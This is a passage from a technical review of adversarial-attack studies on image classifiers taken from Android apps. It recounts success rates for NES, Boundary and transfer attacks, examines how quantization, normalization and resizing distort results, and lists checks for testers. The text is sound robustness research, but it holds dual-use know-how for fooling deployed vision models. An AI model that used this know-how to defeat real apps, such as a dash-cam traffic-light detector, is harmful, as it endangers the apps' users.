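A model's outputs are only numbered, so AdvDroid also ran the pictures through the model to check which number went with which name. It counted only answers with a confidence above 0.7, and labelled an output "banana", for example, if more than 80% of the pictures that the model assigned to it were of bananas. When it found no names at all, it used random starting inputs instead.

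The resulting 46 test sets contained 251,765 images. The white-box tests used 20 sets, with 320 class names, and the black-box tests used 26, with 620.

The attacks were untargeted, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Each model had 50 test images per class, and an attack defeated a model if it succeeded on 80% of that model's test images.

Six of the nine attacks were white-box, including FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), a slower method that treats the search for an adversarial example as an optimization problem. The three black-box attacks were NES, the Boundary Attack, and transfer from a ResNet152 surrogate trained on the target's outputs. The researchers then tested adversarial examples in the apps on a Google Pixel 2 phone by replacing the model's normal input with the altered images.

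### The published counts

Deng and colleagues sort the models by how much work it took to test them. A dash means that they give no result.

| Models | Number | NES | Boundary | Transfer | Any of the nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, ready to test | 21 | 9 | 8 | – | 16 |
| Unprotected, after adapting the input | 156 | 22 | 12 | – | 80 |
| Protected, extracted from the app | 27 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
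| Protected, query-only | 33 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Closed framework, query-only | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **All** | **245** | **43** | **33** | **12** | **116** |

The 16/255 limit applies to the whole table, including the Boundary Attack. That attack's total of only 33 suggests that the researchers enforced the limit and didn't count every wrong label as a success.

In the study's headline result, the share of defeated models rose from 6.53% to 47.35%. Both figures include white-box attacks, so neither is a black-box success rate. The first figure represents 16 of the 245 models, but only 21 were ready to test, so the success rate on those was already 76%. The same attacks later defeated 116 models because the study made more models testable, by working out their input formats or finding ways to extract or query them.

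Black-box attacks were about 23 times slower than white-box ones, averaging 62.43 minutes per model against 2.73.

The last column doesn't reliably show whether protection makes a model harder to fool. The researchers could use white-box attacks on the unprotected models but only three black-box attacks on the query-only ones, and more attacks mean more chances to succeed. The models may also differ in other ways. In the white-box tests, models with high sample success rates generally had more than 10 classes and more than 100 layers. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, and a model with many classes has more of them.

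### Recounting on the same models

The missing entries account for much of the transfer attack's low total. A fairer comparison leaves out the unprotected models and adds up the other three rows:

| | NES | Boundary | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 models with all three results | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 | 3 + 9 + 1 = 13 | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 |
| Model success rate (95% interval) | 18% (10–28%) | 19% (12–30%) | 18% (10–28%) |
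| 41 query-only models | 4 + 3 = 7 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Model success rate (95% interval) | 17% (9–31%) | 24% (14–39%) | 17% (9–31%) |

The intervals show roughly how far each rate could be from the true rate in a larger population of similar models. They use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small counts. The interval for 12 of 68 is centered at (12 + 1.92)/(68 + 3.84), or 19.4%, and extends 1.96 × √(12 × 56/68 + 0.96)/(68 + 3.84), or 9.0 percentage points, in each direction.

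The most and least successful of the three attacks differ by one defeated model out of 68. The Boundary Attack has a larger lead on the 41 query-only models, but the intervals overlap heavily.

The real uncertainty is larger still, because the calculation treats the models as independent. At least 84 of the 245 models were MobileNets, and the study counted two files as distinct models if they differed at all. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) examined a separate collection of 800 distinct models and found many that did similar jobs and came from different versions of the same vendor's software. If one such model resists an attack, its near-copies probably will too.

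NES leads overall because it defeated more unprotected models than the Boundary Attack did, 31 compared with 20. This may be a real advantage, since NES was ahead regardless of how many unprotected models there were, provided the researchers ran both attacks on the same ones. But testers are least likely to need a black-box attack for unprotected models.

Deng and colleagues also support their ranking with the figure 48.86%, which is 43 divided by 88, the sum of 43, 33 and 12. A model defeated by all three attacks counts three times in that sum, so the figure is NES's share of the successes, not the share of models it defeated. It also depends on how many models the researchers tested with the other attacks. If they had run the transfer attack on the unprotected models and defeated 20 of them, as the Boundary Attack did, the sum would be 108. NES's share would then fall to 40%, although NES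 would still have defeated 43 models.

The transfer attack defeated 12 of 68 models, or 17.6%. NES defeated more models, 43, but its success rate was also 17.6% if the researchers ran it on all 245.

### How much the attacks overlap

The paper doesn't list which models each attack defeated, but the column counting models defeated by at least one attack partly shows the overlap. Of the 33 protected query-only models, at least one of the three attacks defeated 9, and the Boundary Attack also defeated 9. These must be the same models, so the Boundary Attack defeated every model that NES or the transfer attack did. A tester who used only NES would have missed 5 of the 9.

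The 8 closed-framework models show the opposite pattern. At least one attack defeated 4 of them. NES and the transfer attack each defeated 3 of those 4, with at least 2 in common, but the Boundary Attack defeated only 1.

At least one attack defeated 9 + 4 = 13 of the 41 query-only models, or 32% (interval 20% to 47%). The Boundary Attack and NES would have defeated 12 or 13 of these, depending on whether the Boundary Attack's one closed-framework success was also one of NES's. The Boundary Attack and the transfer attack would also have defeated 12 or 13. A tester short of time could therefore have dropped either NES or the transfer attack and missed at most one of the 13 models, but dropping both would have missed more.

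Because the attacks ran on the same models, the overlap also allows a better comparison than the intervals do. Only models where one attack succeeded and the other failed help show which is better. In the protected group, the Boundary Attack succeeded where NES failed on 5 models, and the reverse never happened. If the attacks were equally good, a 5–0 split in either direction would happen by chance 1 time in 16. This is weak evidence, especially since nobody had a reason to single out this group before seeing the results. With the closed-framework models included, the split is 5–2 or 6–3, and equally good attacks would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

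Any real difference in the protected group could be due to the type of output the models returned. NES would be less effective against models that returned only labels or coarsely rounded scores, while the Boundary Attack would be unaffected. Deng and colleagues don't report what these models returned.

### The effect of the 80% threshold

An attack that fooled every model on 333 of 500 test images (66.6%) would defeat none of them under the 80% rule, which requires 400.

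That rate matches the 66.60% average that Cao and colleagues reported for their transfer attack on ten apps. Given that average and a range of 34.98% to 91.10% across the apps, between one and six of them would count as defeated under the 80% rule, so the model success rate could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Comparing the 66.60% with the transfer attack's 18% in the recount therefore doesn't show that Cao and colleagues had a much better attack.

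Wu and colleagues set their threshold at 60%. They rebuilt 100 app models in a form that provides gradients, collected 20 images for each, and attacked them with PGD. With a budget of 8, presumably on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, 56 models failed the test, and with a budget of 16, 78 failed. In the Android study, PGD succeeded against 74 of the 204 models in the white-box rows, or 36%, apparently with the same budget.

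The lower threshold probably explains some of that difference, but the two studies also tested different kinds of models. Only 11 of Wu and colleagues' 100 models were ordinary classifiers. More than half changed a picture's style, and for these the researchers measured how much the attack altered the output image. A 60% change in that measure is not equivalent to mislabeling 60% of test images.

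With a fixed threshold, results near it also depend partly on chance. An attack that would fool a two-class model on 78% of all suitable images has roughly a one in three chance of reaching 80 in a random sample of 100 and defeating the model. An attack with a true rate of 82% has about a one in four chance of falling below 80.

The main results don't include sample success rates for the undefeated models, so we mostly don't know how close those models came to the threshold. The transfer attack probably didn't come close on some of them. In a separate experiment, Deng and colleagues plotted its sample success rate against the number of queries, and the rate never rose far above 40%, even after 100,000 queries.

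The threshold also depends on how the researchers treated images that a model misclassified before any attack. In their plot, the models' accuracy on the test images ranges from about 65% to 90%. If they counted the existing errors as successes, the reported success rates overstate the attacks' effect. If they kept those images in the total but not among the successes, no attack could defeat a model with an accuracy below 80%. They don't say which method they used. Cao and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking only images that the app had classified correctly.

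### Whether every model received a proper test

The study reports no successful attack on 129 of the 245 distinct models, but some of those 129 may never have been tested with a working attack. Deng and colleagues state that they tested only image models, yet their results cover all 245, and they list two malware detectors among them. About 70% of the 960 copies took images as input. If the same share held for the distinct models, about 172 of them would be image models, and the 116 models successfully attacked would be 67% of those tested, not 47%.

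A smaller experiment in the same paper also suggests that the main success rates are too low. Before testing some defenses, the researchers attacked 20 randomly selected models with a budget of 0.03, about half the budget used in the main experiment. C&W succeeded on an average of 99.2% of images. It must therefore have succeeded on more than 80% of images for every model, because a single model at 80% would lower the average to 99.0% even if the other 19 were at 100%.

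In the main test, with twice the budget, C&W defeated only 86 of 204 models (42%). If only 42% of the models were really vulnerable, the chance that 20 picked at random would all be vulnerable would be far below one in a million. The most likely explanation is that the researchers chose the 20 from models that already worked well in their test system, and that many of the undefeated models didn't work well in it.

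This doubt affects the success rates more than the comparison between attacks. If some of the 68 models in the recount were unsuitable for testing, all three rates are too low, but the success counts are still 12, 13 and 12.

It isn't clear how many of the unprotected models Deng and colleagues attacked with NES and the Boundary Attack. They describe a rule of using white-box attacks on models that provide gradients and black-box attacks on the rest, but their results don't follow it. Of the 21 models that were ready to test, PGD defeated 16, and no other attack defeated any of the remaining 5. The 9 models that NES defeated must therefore be among PGD's 16, so the researchers ran both white-box and black-box attacks on at least those 9.

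They may not have done so for every unprotected model. At 62.43 minutes each, black-box attacks on all 245 models would have taken about 255 hours, but the reported time for extracting and attacking all the models was about 26 hours. Running attacks in parallel could explain part of the difference.

The 27 extracted models are the only group with results for all nine attacks. On these models, the black-box attacks came close to the white-box ones: C&W and PGD defeated 6 models each, NES and the transfer attack 5 each, and the Boundary Attack 3. The gap was much wider on the unprotected models, where C&W defeated 80 and NES 31. This wider gap is another hint that NES ran on only some of the unprotected models, although the two groups may also differ in other ways.

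The white-box results are also inconsistent. Of the 177 unprotected models, 98 were in the TensorFlow Lite format, which the researchers say provides no gradients and can't be converted back to a format that does. That leaves 79 unprotected models with gradients, but C&W supposedly defeated 80, so the white-box results must include at least one TensorFlow Lite model.

Deng and colleagues say they rebuilt existing transfer attacks to work with this format. Some of the results under the white-box heading may therefore come from a surrogate, which could also explain why the transfer column is blank for unprotected models. FGSM, which takes a single step, defeated 80 models in total, compared with 74 for PGD and 65 for MI-FGSM. This order is also odd, because attacks that take many steps usually do at least as well when the gradients are accurate.

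A new study could avoid much of this confusion by running real white-box attacks and reporting the transfer results separately. This is now possible for most TensorFlow Lite models, because *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* later converted 92.6% of 244 such models into a form that provides gradients.

### Query limits and the choice of attacks

The number of queries behind the black-box results is uncertain. In discussing the transfer attack, Deng and colleagues write that they set no limit, but a footnote gives a threshold of 100,000 queries for training the surrogate. They don't give a query count for NES or the Boundary Attack.

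If each query took 20 milliseconds, the reported 62.43 minutes would allow roughly 187,000 queries. Training the surrogate could use 100,000 of them, leaving 87,000 for NES and the Boundary Attack. For a two-class model with 100 test images, that is about 435 queries per image for each attack, whereas the Boundary Attack typically needs thousands to bring an image within 16/255. A fast server could have handled many more queries, but the query-only models had to run inside their apps. Some attacks may therefore have failed because they ran out of time.

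The study also tested only one method from each family, and its two query-based methods were early ones. The ℓ∞ limit further disadvantaged the Boundary Attack, which minimizes ℓ2 distance. Zheng and colleagues have since implemented many methods from all three families in one benchmark, so a new comparison on phone models could test several from each.

For the transfer attack, the choice of surrogate may matter as much as the method. The main tests used ResNet152, but in a case study the researchers trained a MobileNet with 50,000 queries to imitate the traffic-light model from a dash-cam app. They then made ten adversarial examples, and eight worked on the app's model. That would just meet the 80% threshold, even though the attacks were targeted. The surrogate may have been a better match, or the app's model may have been easier to attack. Ten images are too few to support a firm conclusion,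 since the 95% interval for 8 of 10 runs from 49% to 94%.

No newer study appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on models from real apps. Huang and colleagues' 2026 survey lists eight works on adversarial attacks against mobile models, but only one, Deng and colleagues' study, compares all three families. Four of the others rely on transfer attacks, one tampers with the app's image preprocessing, and two rebuild models so that testers can use white-box attacks. One of these two, *TIM* (2024), seems to be a later version of Wu and colleagues' work and also covers 100 models.

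## Checking the effects of quantization and preprocessing

Some of the 129 undefeated Android models may have resisted attack because they compute with 8-bit numbers. Others may have only seemed to resist because the test used badly prepared images. Success rates alone don't show which explanation applies, so a tester has to check for both.

### What 8-bit rounding does to a perturbation

In the earlier worked example, a quantized MobileNet stored a pixel value of 200 as 201. If an attack lowers that value to 184 or raises it to 216, the model stores 185 or 217. The change is still 16 steps, so rounding at the input removes almost none of the attack's change to an ordinary 8-bit image.

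Rounding inside the network matters more. Many phone networks limit each layer's outputs to between 0 and 6. Spreading 256 integers over that range gives a scale, or step size, of 6/255 (about 0.0235) and a zero point of 0. Dividing an output of 2.000 by the scale gives the integer 85. Small changes near that value can disappear or grow:

| Original output | Altered output | Stored integers | True change | Change after rounding |
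|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.000 | 2.010 | 85 and 85 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 2.000 | 2.015 | 85 and 86 | 0.015 | 0.0235 |
| 2.011 | 2.012 | 85 and 86 | 0.001 | 0.0235 |

These errors tend to cancel across many outputs. Suppose 1,000 outputs, scattered evenly between the rounding steps, each rise by 0.005. About 213 of them cross into the next step and rise by 0.0235, so the total rise is about 5, the same as without rounding. A perturbation that shifts many values together should therefore keep most of its effect, while a probe that changes a single pixel value may have no visible effect.

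Quantization can weaken each family of attack in a different way. A transfer attack usually computes gradients on an unquantized surrogate, and these may not match the quantized target. A score-based attack relies on small score differences, which can be lost to rounding both inside the network and in the final scores. A decision-based attack needs no scores, and if it queries the quantized model directly, a slight shift in the decision boundary doesn't matter. But queries that differ only very slightly may all return the same label, and an image prepared on the unquantized model may end up on the wrong side of the shifted boundary.

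### How much quantization lowers success

Deng and colleagues took 20 unquantized models from real apps, made a quantized copy of each, and ran six white-box attacks on both versions. They raised the budget in small increments to 0.02, or about five pixel steps. At that budget, sample success was generally 5 to 10 percentage points lower on the quantized copies, but only 1 to 2 points lower for C&W.

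The proposed explanation for C&W's advantage is that it depends little on the model's gradients. This is doubtful, because C&W normally follows gradients too. It may do better because it searches for longer, so a few poor gradients affect it less.

Quantization also slowed the transfer attack. To reach the same success rate, a surrogate needed about 32,500 queries to a quantized target, compared with 13,333 to an unquantized one. At 20 milliseconds per query, the extra queries take about six minutes. The gap in success rates narrowed as queries increased, and both rates levelled off at similar values.

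Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, found almost no gap between attacks on the 8-bit and 32-bit versions of two small image classifiers intended for microcontrollers. They used 50,000 queries and trained surrogates on the hard labels returned. For the classifier that sorts small photos into ten classes, the surrogates agreed with either version on about 83% of images. PGD examples made on a surrogate with a perturbation limit of 8/255 lowered the 8-bit version's accuracy by 47.3 percentage points and the 32-bit version's by 44.6. For the classifier that detects people, the drops were 10.4 and 12.1 points.

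A test on an actual phone produced a much larger effect for the Boundary Attack. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati (2021), in *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*, ran three ImageNet networks in TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, the phone versions of two machine-learning systems. Quantization lowered the success rate by a median of 3.55 percentage points for FGSM, 2.43 for an iterative version of FGSM, and 23.77 for the Boundary Attack.

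The paper recommends quantization as a low-overhead defense, but all its adversarial examples were made on unquantized models on a computer. Its test of quantization was therefore a transfer test, even for the Boundary Attack. That attack leaves its images barely across the decision boundary, so a small movement of the boundary can restore the correct label. An attacker who ran it directly on the quantized model would not have this problem.

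### Why some studies disagree

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that quantization made networks easier to fool. Under an FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255, a full-precision network classified 39.3% of small photos correctly, compared with 30.2% for a 5-bit version and 14.1% for a 3-bit version. But on unaltered photos, the 5-bit version was almost as accurate as the original.

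Their explanation is that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers. Once it is large enough, rounding moves values to different quantization levels and enlarges it further. In the first layer of a 3-bit network, rounding reduced the effect of perturbations up to about 3/255 and increased the effect of larger ones.

The number of bits explains the disagreement better than the small number of networks and narrow range of budgets tested. A 3-bit layer has steps 36 times as wide as those of an 8-bit layer with the same range, and the harm Lin and colleagues measured shrank as they increased the number of bits from 2 to 5. Their result is therefore weak evidence about 8-bit phone models. Deng and colleagues discount it partly because it covers only two networks and budgets of 1/255 to 9/255, but their own comparison of quantized and unquantized models stopped at about 5/255.

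Bernhard and colleagues also used very low precision, from 1 to 4 bits. They found that rounding only the weights had no noticeable effect on robustness, but differences appeared when they also rounded the layers' outputs. A tester therefore needs to know whether a model rounds its weights, its layers' outputs or both before attributing a failed attack to quantization.

They also found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between full-precision and quantized networks. However, they had trained each network separately at its own precision, so the networks probably differed in more than rounding. If a developer instead quantizes a phone's classifier after training it, the quantized version should stay much closer to the original.

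### Real robustness or gradient masking?

Quantization could make a model more robust by moving its decision boundary farther from ordinary images. Or it could cause gradient masking, where misclassified images remain as close to the originals as before but are harder for the attack to find.

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, provide useful evidence because they attacked 8-bit models both directly and with images made on the full-precision versions. The table gives the accuracy that remained on a ten-class photo task, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack:

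| Attack | Full-precision model, direct | 8-bit model, direct | 8-bit model, images from full-precision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |

Attacking the 8-bit model directly with ZOO left its accuracy unchanged at 87.5%, but ZOO images made on the full-precision model cut it to 39.6%. The two Square Attacks also worked better by transfer than directly. All three direct attacks therefore missed adversarial examples that existed, which is what gradient masking would cause.

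The Boundary Attack fooled both models, but it needed larger changes to fool the 8-bit model, with an average ℓ2 distance of 1.38 compared with 0.19 for the full-precision model. Costa and Pinto take this as evidence that quantization moves the decision boundary further from the images, but their results with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, suggest otherwise. Images made with AutoAttack on the full-precision model had an average ℓ2 change of only 0.17, yet they cut the 8-bit model's accuracy to 9.8%. The 8-bit model's boundary must still have been close to most of the original images, and the Boundary Attack did not find the nearest part of it.

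This failure would matter under a fixed limit on perturbation size. The Boundary Attack's largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.08 on the 8-bit model, above the Android study's limit of 0.063. Many of its images would therefore count as failures under that limit, even though smaller perturbations fooled the model.

Costa and Pinto also suggest that quantization changes the gradients' direction. On two of their three tasks, they report a cosine similarity of zero between the full-precision and quantized models' gradients, which means the gradients were at right angles. That is hard to reconcile with how well AutoAttack's images transferred. By contrast, Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, measured similarities of 0.998 and 0.996 for 8-bit versions of two networks that classify brain signals.

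Rehman and Shafique also use a measure that helps to detect masking:

transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy on transferred examples) ÷ (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

A value near 1 means that transferred examples do as much damage as a direct attack. The values were 0.994 and 0.979 for examples made at full precision and tested on the 8-bit networks. The direct attack used gradients that ignore rounding, which avoids the flat spots that rounding creates. PGD then left one network's accuracy at 22.6% with quantization and 22.8% without, so quantization gave it no protection.

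The formula gives (87.5 − 29.9) ÷ (87.5 − 82.3), or about 11, for Costa and Pinto's ℓ∞ Square Attack. A value so far above 1 strongly suggests that the problem lies in the direct attack.

Transfer attacks are the best of the three black-box families at distinguishing gradient masking from robustness, provided the surrogate is close to the target, ideally the unquantized version of the same model. If transferred examples also fail, the result is ambiguous because the surrogate may be a poor match.

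A decision-based attack can show that a model isn't robust by finding an image within the budget that the model mislabels, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. Score-based attacks are the least reliable test of robustness because small probes produce the same flat scores on a robust model as on one with masked gradients. Larger probes that change the whole image can help, as Bernhard and colleagues found when SPSA succeeded where ZOO failed.

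Huckelberry and colleagues also argue that quantized models only look robust because the usual attacks are poorly suited to them. They are probably right, but their comparison exaggerates the advantage of their own transfer attack. They gave it a perturbation budget of 0.03 and compared it with Costa and Pinto's ℓ∞ Square Attack, whose perturbations averaged 0.01. They also say their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized models, but it did about as well on the 32-bit versions.

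8-bit quantization seems to provide little real robustness, but it can distort comparisons between attacks by making score-based and decision-based methods look worse than they would with better settings. The published Android counts don't separate quantized models from the rest, so the size of this effect on those counts is unknown.

### Mistakes that make a model look robust

A broken test can also produce a very low success rate. Costa and Pinto's Boundary Attack did not change a person detector's accuracy, with or without quantization. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute this to the simple boundary between the detector's two classes.

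But a two-class model has to give random noise one of its two labels, and that label is wrong for every photo of the other class. The Boundary Attack should therefore have had a starting point for many of the photos. AutoAttack reduced the same full-precision detector's accuracy to 1.3%, so a fault in the Boundary Attack's setup is a more likely explanation than a robust model.

Normalization is an easy place to make a mistake, because even standard networks use different rules. These are the ones that Eslami Abyane and Hemmati list, with the result for a red pixel value of 200:

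| Network | Rule | Red value of 200 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 and InceptionV3, TensorFlow | Subtract 127.5, then divide by 127.5 | 0.57 |
| ResNet50, TensorFlow | Put the channels in blue-green-red order, then subtract each channel's average | 76.3 |
| All three networks, PyTorch | Divide by 255, subtract each channel's average, then divide by its spread | 1.31 |

Suppose a tester attacks the first kind of model but only divides the pixel values by 255. A value of 200 then becomes 0.78, the input that 227.5 would normally produce, instead of 0.57. Black becomes equivalent to mid-grey, and the whole photo becomes paler. The perturbation also has half its intended strength, because a change of 16 pixel steps has the effect of 8.

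If the mistake is only in the tester's copy of the model, the tester prepares the attack images for the wrong conditions, and the attack may look weak when the app processes them correctly. If the mistake is in the final test, the model may misclassify the photos before any attack, which can make the attack look strong.

The wrong label order can be just as misleading. In the traffic-light app, swapping "red" and "green" would make a correctly classified red light look like an error. A targeted attack meant to turn red into green would push the image towards red, the label it already had.

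Such mistakes are common when testers have to work out the labels themselves. Deng and colleagues' tool identified the outputs incorrectly in 53 of 562 cases, or 9.4%.

### How saving and resizing weaken a perturbation

Attack software usually works with fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole ones. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by only about a third of an 8-bit step, so saving the image erases it. A budget of 0.005, which Eslami Abyane and Hemmati used for FGSM, allows changes of 1.275 steps. If the original pixel values are whole, saving the image reduces these changes to 1 step, a loss of 22%.

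Images from decision-based attacks are especially likely to stop working when they are saved or processed. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati's Boundary Attack images all fooled the network before saving, but many no longer did after conversion to 8 bits. They saved these images as PNG files, which preserve every 8-bit value. JPEG compression discards some detail, which can remove part of the perturbation. When Deng and colleagues tested JPEG compression and another image transformation as defenses on 20 app models, the samples' success rate fell by an average of 17.0%.

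Resizing can remove more of the perturbation. Suppose an app halves an image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. If an attack raises two pixels in a block by 16 steps and lowers the other two by 16, the changes cancel out. If it raises three and lowers one, the average rises by 8 steps. If the direction is random for each pixel, the perturbation disappears from about three blocks in eight, and the average size of the change falls from 16 steps to 6.

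The loss is greater with a full-size camera photo. Shrinking 3,000 pixels to 224 combines about 13 pixels in each direction, so averaging would reduce a random pattern of 16-step changes to about 1 step. Some resizing methods instead read only a few pixels from each area.

One solution is to make the perturbation at the model's input size and then enlarge it, so that all the pixels in a block change together. Another is to include the app's exact resizing method in the attack. The tester also has to match any cropping. For two of their networks, for example, Eslami Abyane and Hemmati shrank the shorter side of each image to 256 pixels and kept the central 224 by 224 square. An app that squeezes the whole photo into a square would shift and stretch a perturbation made for that crop.

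### Checks to run before trusting the result

1. **Measure clean accuracy for each class.** If nearly all red lights come back as green, the labels are probably swapped. A drop across all classes suggests a problem with normalization, resizing or colour order.

2. **Compare the test model with the app.** Send the same photos through both and compare the labels and, where possible, the scores. Deng and colleagues found that 98.55% of the models they checked agreed with the app to within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 between the outputs. That limit can still hide a changed label. Scores of 0.52 and 0.48 are only 0.099 away from scores of 0.45 and 0.55, but the winner is different.

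3. **Repeat the comparison with adversarial examples.** These often lie close to a boundary, where small differences matter. Rehman and Shafique compared a simulated 8-bit network with a version running on a small computer. Accuracy differed by only 0.23 percentage points on clean inputs, yet the two versions gave different answers to 2.6% of them. Agreement on adversarial inputs was similar, at 97.8%.

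4. **Try a very large budget.** With ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn any photo into the same plain grey square. No classifier can identify the original from that, so an attack that still rarely succeeds isn't working properly.

5. **Measure success after each processing step.** This shows where the perturbation stops working.

In an invented example, a tester starts with 100 adversarial examples and applies the steps in order:

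| Step | Examples that still fool the model |
|---|---|
| Unquantized copy, before saving | 96 |
| Unquantized copy, after saving as PNG | 93 |
| Unquantized copy, after the app's resizing | 41 |
| Quantized model in the app | 38 |

Resizing stopped 52 of the examples from working, while moving to the quantized model in the app reduced the number that worked by only 3. If a report gave only the final 38%, readers might credit quantization with protecting the model. The tester should add the app's resizing to the attack and run it again.

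## Checking the ranking against laboratory benchmarks and live services

Laboratory benchmarks run dozens of attacks on the same networks under the same limits, so they are a good way to check whether any of the three families is reliably ahead, although they don't use models from real apps. Earlier comparisons couldn't check this. For their 2021 survey, Mahmood and Rathbun had only the success rates that separate papers had published under different conditions, so they also proposed a mathematical framework for deciding when such results are comparable.

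### A leader in each family

The latest version of BlackboxBench covers 16 score-based, 13 decision-based and 30 transfer attacks. Zheng and colleagues ran 14,950 evaluations, each testing one attack on one network under one goal and norm, using CIFAR-10's small photos and sets of 1,000 ImageNet images. For query-based attacks, the ℓ∞ budget was 0.03, about half the Android study's. Untargeted attacks could use 10,000 queries per image, and targeted attacks 100,000, because most targeted attacks failed completely with 10,000.

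Zheng and colleagues rank the attacks within each family but don't name an overall winner. Their top score-based attack is MCG, which trains an image generator on surrogates and adapts it to the target. The top decision-based attack is CISA, which makes an adversarial example on a surrogate, then uses the target's labels to shrink the perturbation. The top untargeted transfer attack is SIA, which applies different transformations to different parts of the image before computing gradients. The top targeted transfer attack is the Bayesian Attack, which attacks many variations of one surrogate at once.

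The leaders of both query-based families thus depend on surrogates too. On three of the four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the BlackboxBench leaderboard, MCG's median query count was one, so at least half of its successes there came from transfer. Among methods that don't use surrogates, Square Attack and RayS were the best random-search attacks in their respective families.

### From zero to 10,000 queries

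The table below gives the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 results for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, which show how much the ranking depends on the query limit. The figures for 1,000 queries are bounds calculated from the published averages and medians. For example, Square Attack's successes took 79 queries on average, so at most 7.9% of them can have needed 1,000 or more, because a larger share would by itself raise the average above 79.

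| Attack | Family | No queries | Within 1,000 | Within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Transfer | 68–77% | 68–77% | 68–77% |
| Bayesian Attack | Transfer | 97–99.9% | 97–99.9% | 97–99.9% |
| Square Attack | Score-based | – | At least 90% | 98.6% |
| NES | Score-based | – | At least 60% | 99.8% |
| Sign Flip Attack | Decision-based | – | At least 79% | 100% |
| RayS | Decision-based | – | At least 50% | 100% |
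| HopSkipJump | Decision-based | – | At most 46% | 91% |

The transfer ranges cover three surrogates and both norms, while the other rows use ℓ∞.

As a transfer attack, MI-FGSM succeeds more often than the query-based attacks when no queries are allowed, but Square Attack overtakes it by 1,000 queries, and every query-based attack in the table does by 10,000. The Bayesian Attack, also a transfer method, succeeds more often than the query-based attacks, or nearly as often, at all of these query budgets. A tester could therefore rank transfer above or below query-based attacks depending on which transfer method they chose.

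The order of score-based and decision-based attacks also depends on which methods are compared. The Sign Flip Attack, which uses only labels, needed a median of 120 queries, compared with 190 for NES, which uses scores. Decision-based methods also vary widely. Under an ℓ2 budget, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 5% of images, compared with 90% for HopSkipJump and 100% for CISA. The Android study used NES and the Boundary Attack, so its counts are weak evidence about what newer methods in either family could do.

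These transfer results are close to a best case, because the surrogates and the target were trained on the same ten-class dataset. They may also count images that the target already misclassified, which could raise the success rates by up to about five percentage points. Neither advantage applies to the query-based attacks.

In targeted attacks, MI-FGSM's success rate on ResNet-50 falls to between 21% and 54%. Square Attack still succeeds on every image under ℓ∞, with a median of 389 queries. The medians for RayS, NES and HopSkipJump are 1,254, 1,365 and 3,209 respectively. Of these four, only Square Attack would succeed on more than half the images within 1,000 queries.

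Small differences on the leaderboard are somewhat suspect because someone probably copied a row by mistake. For targeted attacks on ResNet-50, two different methods under different norms have the same success rate (22%), average query count (12,381.3) and median query count (8,654).

### Changing the budget or the target

Zheng and colleagues also attacked an ImageNet ResNet-50 with score-based methods at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. No attack fooled more than 31% of images at the smallest budget. At the largest, NES fooled 79% and all the others fooled 100%. NES would have missed the Android study's 80% threshold on this network even with twice that study's budget. Comparing attacks at a single budget can mislead, since most of these had the same success rate at 32/255.

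The ranking of transfer attacks can change as the budget grows. Most attacks improved at about the same rate between 0.01 and 0.08, but four methods that try to alter the meaningful features of an image did badly with small budgets and very well with large ones. For example, a more conventional attack changed the label of a dam photo to "groyne", a similar-looking sea barrier, with a budget of only 0.01. The four feature-based attacks failed at that budget because the network still recognized the dam. At 0.04, they shifted the network's attention to other parts of the image.

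The target model matters just as much. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, most query-based attacks worked less well against ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, than against ResNet-50 or VGG-19. They attribute this to smoother decision boundaries. However, their query-based tests didn't include a network designed for phones. They used MobileNet-v2 only as a target for transfer attacks, so we can't use their benchmark to rank the three attack families on it.

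A newer benchmark gives more detail on transfer to that network. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and ran them under common settings. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the same as in the Android study. These are some of their untargeted results:

| Attack | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
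|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 33.6% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| FGSM | 48.2% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 53.4% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.9% | 57.3% | 31.9% |
| GRA | 83.5% | 81.9% | 46.3% |
| RAP | 85.9% | 63.0% | 23.8% |

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) looks for image changes that still fool the classifier after a further slight disturbance. It does slightly better on MobileNet-v2 than GRA, another method that refines the gradient, but only about half as well as GRA on ViT.

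Under the Android study's 80% rule, this MobileNet-v2 would count as defeated by RAP or GRA but not by MI-FGSM, even with the same surrogate, images and budget. A transfer attack may therefore defeat few mobile models simply because the attack is old.

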